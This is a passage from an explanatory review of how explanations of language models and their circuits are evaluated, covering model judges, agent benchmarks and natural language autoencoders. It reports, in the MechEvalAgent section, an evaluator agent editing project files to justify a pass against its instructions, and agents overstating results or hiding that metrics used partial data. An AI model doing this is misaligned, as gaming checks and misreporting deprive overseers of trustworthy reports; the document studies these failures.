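Similar ratings from several models do not necessarily confirm a result. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied whether quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, makes a model worse at explaining its own answers. They had three model judges and 48 people rate the same explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations came from three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, each in its original form and in three quantized forms.

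The trustworthiness ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were strongly correlated (0.862), but Gemma3-27B's ratings correlated with neither (0.012 and −0.088). No model's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings. The highest was 0.507, between DeepSeek-R1's ratings and the human ratings of trustworthiness.

This comparison is weak because each correlation is based on only 12 points, one average per model version. With 12 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. A result of 0.507 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.8, so it doesn't show that the judges and the people disagreed.

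In the averages that Wang and colleagues published, people gave one version, a quantized 32-billion-parameter model, a trust rating of 2.55, much lower than any other. Both model judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, also rated it lowest. Without it, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1 and the people falls from 0.507 to about −0.25, while the correlation between the two judges rises from 0.862 to about 0.95. The judges therefore agreed almost perfectly with each other about differences among the other 11 versions that people either didn't see or saw the other way round.

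DeepSeek-R1 also scored those 11 versions much higher than people did, with averages between 4.73 and 5.00 compared with 2.92 to 3.51. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real differences were small and that the judges fell back on surface features such as fluency and length. Two models with similar training could easily share this habit, and their agreement would then not be evidence of how good the explanations are.

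Which models agreed with each other also changed with the type of explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with counterfactual examples, in which a model edits a text just enough to change its own answer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B no longer agreed at all, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma3-27B now agreed moderately on trustworthiness (0.646). All three models' ratings correlated weakly or negatively with the human ratings.

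In XAI-Arena, agreement between model judges depended on which models were compared. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also sent their 9,988 text-only prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. On overall interpretability, the correlation was 0.673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, but −0.015 between Claude and Mistral. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' conclusion that different models capture broadly similar patterns holds for GPT-5.4 and Claude on most dimensions and for all three models on transparency, but not for all three on interpretability.

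### Rating faithfulness from the text alone

GPT-5.4 never ran the models whose explanations it rated, so it couldn't check how closely an explanation reflected a model's reasoning. It did know the explanation method and the type of model, and its training data presumably included a great deal about both. Its faithfulness ratings were on average 2.23 points higher for SHAP than for LIME, and 0.81 points higher for explanations of logistic regression than for explanations of neural networks. A judge could produce this pattern from the reputations of the methods and models without looking at the explanations.

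Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these ratings with a test that does run the model. The test removes input features in the order of importance given by a SHAP or LIME explanation and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the output a lot. The correlation between this test and GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings was −0.127, so the ratings were almost useless for predicting the test's result.

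The ratings did correlate with stability (between 0.66 and 0.75, depending on the measure). An explanation is stable if it stays roughly the same when the input changes slightly. However, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note, SHAP tends to be more stable than LIME and also got higher faithfulness ratings, which could produce much of the correlation. Explanations can also be stable but wrong, if the method makes the same mistake every time.

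Adding a plot to the text raised GPT-5.4's ratings on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness. A plot may well make an explanation easier to understand, but it can't make what the explanation says more accurate.

None of the nine measures that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used assesses whether an explanation is faithful to the network. A model could choose a flower's label from its colour and then correctly write that the flower has broad petals. That explanation would contain no hallucination, but it would misstate how the model reached its answer.

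Ratings of this kind measure plausibility, whatever the scale is called. A stronger judge wouldn't solve the problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the necessary information. The same applies to explanations of a network's internals. If a judge only reads the label "legal clauses" and rates how good it sounds, its score has little to do with the feature. Detection and fuzzing avoid this by having the judge use the label to make predictions, which are then checked against real activations. Their scores also match human ratings fairly well, but the check against activations is the better reason to use them.

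### What people can judge

Agreement with people is only a useful standard if people can recognise a faithful explanation. Wang and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that they can. As well as collecting ratings, they ran a faithfulness test that adds a misleading hint to the question, such as a suggested answer. An explanation fails if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the model's answer. On the dataset from the user study, 95.6 per cent of the explanations from the largest unquantized model passed, and 90.2 per cent of those from the smallest. But people gave the largest model a slightly lower trust rating than the smallest (3.38 against 3.47). Across all 12 model versions, the correlation between trust ratings and pass rates was only about 0.15.

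Twelve averages are too few to rule out a stronger relationship. But there is no obvious way the participants could have done better, because they saw only a question, an answer and an explanation, none of which reveals whether a hint would have changed the answer. A model that only reads the explanation is in the same position. The participants did agree with one another fairly well (0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so they were responding to something, possibly how convincing the text was.

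A more demanding test is whether people can use an explanation. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tried this with a method called GloVE. The model being explained was itself a judge that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. For each decision, a language model suggests reasons for and against. A separate tool identifies the words that most affected the decision, and GloVE discards any reason those words don't support. In one example, the judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. According to the explanation, it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". GloVE then merges many such explanations into a short list of general rules.

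Gajcin and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of prompts on which the rules gave the same decision as the judge, which was as high as 98 per cent on one dataset. They also recruited 18 people from their own organisation. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw rules from an older method based on individual words. Each person predicted the judge's decision on ten prompts. The GloVE group was right 60 per cent of the time and the other group 58 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that the participants struggled to understand the rules, and that faithful explanations may be harder to interpret.

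Alternatively, the rules may not have been good enough for these prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset for finding models that are too cautious, and the rules did worse there than on most other datasets. When a program applied them, they matched one judge's decisions 74 per cent of the time and another's 60 per cent. Even someone who followed the rules perfectly would have been right about the second judge only about 60 per cent of the time.

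The GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful (p = 0.04) but didn't predict much better. Participants also rated several other qualities, so one result at this significance level could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is a small example of people liking an explanation for reasons other than what it helps them do.

### The case for people as final judges

One response is to test whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes, instead of asking their opinion of it. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Barez, proposes a system built around this idea. In its main example, a family doctor doubts a diagnosis suggested by a medical model and asks for the reasons. The system inspects the model's internals and reports, in medical terms, that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common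 in that age group. The doctor knows the patient belongs to a smaller group in which this assumption fails, and says so. An agent then finds the components responsible and permanently edits the model.

Barez gives several reasons for putting experts in this position. Doctors, lawyers and engineers know things about their fields that no training set contains, and current interpretability research mostly leaves them out. A system trained only to answer questions about activations accurately might produce explanations that sound right but don't help an expert find errors. And an explanation that persuades an expert to trust a wrong answer has failed, even if the expert is satisfied with it. The main measure would therefore be the error detection rate. Researchers would give experts predictions with known errors and count how many they catch with the explanation, with no explanation, and with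 the model's own account of its reasoning. They would also count how often an explanation leads experts to reject a correct prediction.

Testing whether an explanation helps an expert find known errors is much better than asking for a rating, because known errors provide a right answer, but it only tests usefulness. Barez argues that if an explanation enables an expert to see an error they couldn't see before, it has captured something real. That doesn't always follow. The mention of iron deficiency might remind the doctor of the patient's background even if the model had ignored the fatigue, so a false explanation of the network would still help the doctor catch the error. Barez partly addresses this with a separate test of faithfulness, in which researchers change whatever the explanation names as important and check whether the output changes as predicted.

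The proposed corrections also need an independent check. In another of Barez's examples, a doctor finds that hair colour has affected a medical model's advice about surgery. The system changes the model's weights until an investigator, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. The system then confirms the correction by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But the edit was designed to produce that answer, and might do so by hiding the information from the investigator without removing its effect on the advice. Changing the hair colour in a patient's record and comparing the advice would be a more convincing test.

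Barez presents this as a proposal, so there are no results yet on how many errors experts would catch. The experts would also judge only the finished explanation, without seeing the network themselves. Language models would choose what to investigate, read the activations and write the explanation.

### The case for model judges

Gajcin and colleagues, who study the risks of model judges, accept the main argument for using them, that human feedback would be ideal but is expensive and hard to scale. In XAI-Arena, 48 participants received £6.50 each and produced 2,304 ratings in total. At that rate, matching GPT-5.4's 138,016 ratings would take almost 2,900 people and cost about £18,700. That is affordable for a single study with members of the public, but doctors or interpretability researchers would cost far more, and collecting human ratings for tens of millions of SAE features would be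 infeasible.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also stress reproducibility. Human ratings vary with the participants' expertise and the task, which makes studies hard to compare, whereas a model can apply the same prompt and settings to every explanation. They acknowledge that a model's answers may vary between runs even with fixed settings, and that rewording the prompt might change the results, but they tested neither possibility. The results with Mistral also suggest that this consistency may last only as long as researchers keep the same judge, and providers regularly retire old models.

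A model judge's errors are also consistent. Some of the quirks of 48 people cancel out in the average, but a model that prefers longer explanations will apply that preference in all 138,016 judgments. An explainer might also mislead its judge, either on purpose or because its training rewarded high scores, and a judge that sees only the explanation would have trouble noticing.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues would use model judges to screen large numbers of explanations and pick out those that need human attention, not to replace people. For that to work, the judge has to be good at spotting bad explanations. People also have to check some of the explanations it passes as well as those it flags, because otherwise nobody would discover the errors it consistently misses. These reviewers need more than the text of the explanation, such as known errors to find or a way to run the model.

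## Agents that explain circuits, graded against experts and against known answers

A judge can check an explanation more reliably with a correct answer to compare it to. For circuits, researchers have tried taking correct answers from published analyses by human experts and from small networks trained to follow a known program.

The explainers in these tests are agents, meaning language models that choose and run their own experiments. Their job begins once a circuit's components are known. Software now does much of the work of finding those components, but researchers still spend a lot of time working out what each one does.

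### Repeating published analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 example prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit, and studies one component at a time. It can look up how strongly an attention head attends to each earlier token, run activation patching, and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output into next-token probabilities as if that output were the model's final state.

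In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses to explain them, and chooses experiments to test those hypotheses. It stops when it is ready to state a final hypothesis. In one run, it studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (head 9.9) on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

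In the first results, the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything and made that person's name more probable. The agent considered whether the head attends to the recipient of a gift, to whoever isn't acting regardless of the verb, or to certain positions in the sentence. The agent then tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that the head attends to the human recipient of an action and makes that person's name more probable. The experts who published the circuit called this head, 9.9, a "name mover" and gave it much the same role.

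Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups the descriptions by function, without running further experiments. Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published analyses.

| Task | Model | Components | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
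| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The judge, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the expert description that matched it best. The main score was the share of components for which the judge picked the group where the experts had put that component. A second score did the same for the descriptions of whole groups. A third compared the agent's grouping with the experts' without using a judge.

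Some circuits are easier tests than others because the judge chooses from a short list. In the circuit for years, the experts have two groups, one with only attention heads and the other with only MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. A judge could match every description in that circuit correctly just by noticing which type of component it described.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each analysis of a component. Its scores were fairly high, though it usually fell short of full agreement with the experts. A much simpler one-shot baseline, in which Claude wrote its description in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well. Being able to run its own experiments didn't consistently raise the agent's score, so either the extra experiments added little or the test couldn't detect what they added.

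### Errors and omissions in the experts' answers

The experts may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 passages of general text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

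That result is evidence against the label as a general description of the head. It is weaker evidence against Tigges and colleagues' finding, because they were describing the head's role in the IOI task, and a head can behave more regularly on one kind of sentence than on text in general. The label "previous-token head" could refer to the head's behavior in either setting.

The LLaMA circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. The experts labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues measured all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts, and one did so in 2 per cent. When the researchers applied the logit lens to another head, its top prediction was a wrong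 object from the prompt 66 per cent of the time.

A patching test gave less reason to doubt the group. If a head helps the model find the correct object, replacing its output should not make that object more probable. For every head, the replacement raised the probability by 1 per cent or more in at most 18 per cent of prompts. But a head with no effect would also pass, so the test doesn't confirm that all 40 are value fetchers.

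The comparison also leaves out anything the agent finds beyond the published description. The agent tested head 9.9 on sentences about companies and reported that the head works only for human names. "Name mover" would be the best match whether that finding is a correct addition to the expert account or an error. The agent also claimed that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested.

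Haklay and colleagues think the agent's main advantage over the one-shot system is that it can test its ideas on new prompts. A score based only on final answers does not measure this ability.

### Recalling the answer from memory

The IOI circuit is one of the best-known results in the field, and descriptions of it were evidently in Claude's training data. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no experiments or web access, and asked it to recall the circuit. In the answer they print, Claude listed, by layer and number, all 16 heads that make up five of the six published groups, and put each in the right group. It also made two wrong additions to one group. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too.

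This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses and most of its descriptions didn't use the experts' terms. Its imperfect scores might also have suggested that it was working from the evidence.

A model may not need to have memorised a paper to reproduce its conclusions. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, it said every time that it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often guessed an overall method close to the published one. Researchers have studied only a few kinds of circuit in detail, and the same roles come up repeatedly, so a model with general knowledge of the field can make a good guess from the task alone.

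To find out whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled the numbers in each experimental result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The system receives the real result at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. The scores of both the agent and the one-shot system fell substantially once α passed 0.7. Recall alone can't explain their performance, because if Claude were only reciting the published circuit, its score should have stayed about the same as α increased.

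The scores hardly changed for α below 0.7, possibly because Claude was filling the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the recipient's name and 0.05 to each of four other tokens, and shuffling moves the 0.8 to one of the others. At α = 0.7, the recipient's weight is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, while the false peak is 0.575. The false peak is larger in a single prompt, but if it lands on a different token each time and the recipient's weight stays raised, a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing several prompts.

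The test also can't rule out that Claude used both memory and evidence. Claude had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that remembered the circuit might use that memory to interpret ambiguous results, but abandon it when the results clearly contradicted it. Its scores would then fall at high noise, as Claude's did. The researchers ran the test only on the IOI task, so it gives no direct evidence about the other circuits.

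### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes as a result. For each pair of heads, the researchers exchanged one set, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and then did the same with the other set. They defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as the average of the two changes:

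dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It equals ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where P is the set of probabilities before the exchange, Q is the set after it, and M is the average of the two. It is zero when the exchange leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for a grouping is the average over all heads.

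| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings did much better than random ones on every task, so the test measures something that experts recognise. The agent's average score was above random on every task too, but it was lower than the experts' and usually close to zero. The agent's best runs beat the experts on three of the five tasks. Across runs, groupings with better swap scores tended to agree more with the experts', except on Pythia, where the correlation was about zero (0.034). A researcher could therefore run an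 agent several times and keep the grouping with the best swap score.

The experts' score of 0.02 for coloured objects is hard to interpret. Their grouping may be poor, or heads with the same role may not be interchangeable in that model. Two heads that barely affect the output would also appear interchangeable, even if their roles differed.

The larger limitation is that the swap test checks only which heads belong together. An agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them as detecting punctuation, and get the same score as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

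### Checking how the agent reached its answer

The experts' answers and the swap test can't show whether an agent's conclusions follow from its experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check this. It receives the plan, code, data and report of an interpretability project and answers yes-or-no questions about them, including whether the researchers carried out the plan, whether the results support the conclusion and whether the code runs. One agent repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the expected numbers, and another compares the outcomes. MechEvalAgent also tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

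Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten addressing open questions. Human researchers published the other ten. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check.

One agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and reported that what it found "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, which means that the circuit on its own slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. Haklay and colleagues describe this danger. A judge that compared only the agent's conclusion with the published one might have marked it correct.

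Other errors were harder to see in the reports. An agent studying acronyms calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The result was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the same project, described an agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started from.

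Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of the checks. Versions that couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, agreed with the experts on about 45 per cent. This is good evidence that running the code matters.

The 51 extra failures are weaker evidence for MechEvalAgent than they seem, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, while only one expert assessed each project. Three attempts will usually turn up more problems than one, and more false alarms. The experts rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three co-wrote the paper. Some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether copying a block of code to use it on new data counts as redundant.

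In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions prohibited this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes to them. Tan acknowledged in his talk that the team didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

A project could pass every check and still reach a false conclusion, because a careful experiment can fail to rule out another explanation. To find out how often this happens, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know.

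### Circuits trained to follow a program

Testing explainers on known answers goes back at least to FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues. Its explainers write open-ended descriptions of functions whose workings they can't see, but it doesn't focus on circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench to test explanations of circuits. It contains 84 circuits with 163 components, and the correct role of each component comes from a program that a person wrote.

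The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. An existing compiler, Tracr, can turn these programs into networks, but the weights look nothing like those of a trained model. An earlier benchmark, InterpBench, therefore contains networks trained to match the compiled ones. The training aligns each chosen component with a variable in the program and penalises contributions from the rest of the network. Khan and colleagues wrote a description of each component in these networks. They left out the IOI circuits because an agent might remember them.

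One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the trained network, an MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The correct tag is "indicator" for the MLP, because it detects a property, and "aggregator" for the head, because it summarises several positions. The other three tags are "router" (moves content between positions), "mapper" (transforms a value) and "combiner" (merges several signals).

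Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it plans and runs code to observe the activations, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, the agent tries again, making up to three attempts in total. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. It receives the list of tags only at the end, then chooses one for each component and describes what the whole circuit does.

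For the MLP that marks "x", HyVE observed that the output for "x" was very different from the outputs for other tokens, which were very similar to one another. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and the model behaved almost exactly as if the "x" had been that other token. The reverse replacement made the model treat another token as an "x".

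Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag for the component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of the component's description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Share of code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

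The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple guess would get most of the tags right. A component's name reveals whether it is an attention head or an MLP, and in this benchmark every aggregator and router is an attention head and everything else is an MLP. Calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent. Qwen barely beat that, and even Claude beat it by only 15 percentage points.

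The task scores have a different weakness, because an agent can often work out the task from the examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. On 31 tasks, Claude Code described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did (0.767), but it ran an intervention in only 15 and never loaded the network in four. HyVE's instructions also say that HyVE should follow the examples if they conflict with what it found in the circuit.

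The quality of an agent's component descriptions is therefore the best measure of whether it understood the circuit, and it is also where the three strongest models got their lowest scores. Gemini scored 0.59, a little over half of the available credit, on circuits with only about two components on average.

### Two judges and the lower score

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently scored each component's description 0 if it was wrong, 1 if it was partly right and 2 if it was correct. Khan and colleagues rescaled the scores to a 0–1 range. For each answer, they kept the lower of the two judges' scores because they considered it worse to accept a false claim about a mechanism than to give an incomplete one too little credit.

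This rule also limits favouritism, because neither judge can raise a score alone. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions somewhat higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4's descriptions got 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, while Gemini's got 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4. The rule does not protect against mistakes that both judges make.

To check the judges, two people rated all four models' descriptions of 17 components. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They repeated the comparison on a larger set of descriptions by GPT-5.4 and Claude only, so the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures.

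| What they rated | Set | Between the two people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | All four models | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Component descriptions | GPT-5.4 and Claude | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Task descriptions | All four models | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Task descriptions | GPT-5.4 and Claude | 0.96 | 0.86 |

These judges did much better than most of those that rated explanations without a correct answer to compare them with. They had an easier job, since they only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and language models seem able to do that reliably. The human raters also had the correct answer in front of them.

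### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' first hypotheses were mostly reasonable. On the 17 components that people checked, those from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from the agent's observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. Qwen's averaged 1.41 and often lost points for including details that weren't in its observations.

Testing the hypotheses was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests (1.71 out of 2), but only about half of its code ran. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker (1.24). Gemini was between the two on both measures. The human raters agreed less about the quality of tests than about anything else they scored (kappa of 0.37), so the exact differences are uncertain. Many of the coding errors were mundane, such as lists of numbers with the wrong dimensions or positions off by one. Better software tools might prevent many of these mistakes.

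A poor test can leave a false detail in an otherwise correct explanation. In the circuit that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, the attention head attends equally to all the positions so far and averages the marks that show which ones contain "x". One description wrongly had the head giving more attention to positions containing "x". One agent planned to test its account of this head by replacing the head's output with a constant average and checking whether the fraction changed. The fraction should change under either account, so the test would show that the head matters but not how it works.

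Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the testing stage. The quality of component descriptions fell by 6 or 7 points out of 100 for Gemini and Claude, but by only 1 point for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Many of GPT-5.4's tests had failed to run anyway, so removing the stage had less effect. They still think every hypothesis needs a test, because nobody should accept an untested guess as an explanation, even if it turns out to be right.

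### A circuit in Llama

The benchmark's networks are small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts like "A+B+C=". Its discoverers published it after the reported training cutoffs of the models that Khan and colleagues tested, so those models are less likely to have recalled the answer from training. One of the discoverers also worked on HyVE.

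Khan and colleagues established the correct roles with their own interventions on 99 sums, rather than taking them from a program. They chose ten components and deliberately included four that look important but aren't. One late MLP, for example, gives the strongest signal for the right answer under the logit lens, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
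|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's best finding was a backup attention head. Claude first proposed that the head carries the third number to the end of the prompt, but rejected the idea when removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head takes over only when two others are missing, and confirmed this by removing all three. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, removing the two stronger heads left accuracy at 41 per cent, and removing the backup as well reduced it to 12 per cent.

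Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, by a small margin, but did worst here. It often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component affects the answer, the mistake the four decoys were meant to expose. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of an ordinary model.

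### Computations that nobody has described

The known answers in AgenticInterpBench also can't show whether an agent would notice a computation that people have no description for, or would force a familiar label onto it. Every component in the benchmark has a role that fits in an English sentence, because a person first wrote it as a line of a program and training then pushed the network towards that role. An agent that can only find familiar concepts could therefore get a perfect score. This limitation is an inference from the benchmark's design, and Khan and colleagues don't report it.

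Published expert analyses have the same limitation, since they contain only what the experts managed to put into words. The swap test comes closer to avoiding it because it can show that two heads do the same thing without anyone naming what they do, but it can't show whether that function can be named.

The MLP in layer 20 of the Llama circuit illustrates the difficulty. Removing it lowers accuracy from 100 to 74 per cent, so it matters. Khan and colleagues checked whether its output represents the answer, or the sum of any two of the three numbers, and found little sign of either. They labelled it a "latent arithmetic feature builder", which roughly means that it produces something useful for the sum. A more thorough investigation might find an ordinary description. The test would currently mark an agent correct for giving the same vague answer, but it has no reference answer that could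 confirm an exact account of what the MLP computes.

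## Explanations that must allow the activation to be rebuilt

When researchers have no correct answer to grade an explanation against, they can use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to test it against the activation itself. One model describes the activation in words, and a second reconstructs the original numbers from those words alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation.

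Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained NLAs for three Claude models and used them in safety audits before release. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently arrived at a very similar design, which he called cycle-consistent activation oracles.

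### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with a placeholder token in the vector's place. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, as it would respond to any other prompt.

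The reconstructor receives only these passages. It consists of the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from. For the Claude models, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through. The researchers apply a learned linear adjustment to the reconstructor's output at the last token to get the rebuilt activation.

Training the pair from scratch was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read the same shortened texts and listed the four or five features that mattered most for predicting what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

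One of these texts was a history of a purge at the Korean court in 1519, which broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's list included the unfinished title, the formal style of the chronicle, and the move from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting. Claude saw only the text, so its list was an informed guess about what the activation contained. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

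After the warm start, the two models train together without any more summaries. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes an explanation z and the reconstructor turns it into a list of numbers, AR(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanations lead to a smaller distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and a penalty when its writing drifts too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

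Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the copies) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.3) for the first activation and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced the mean, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

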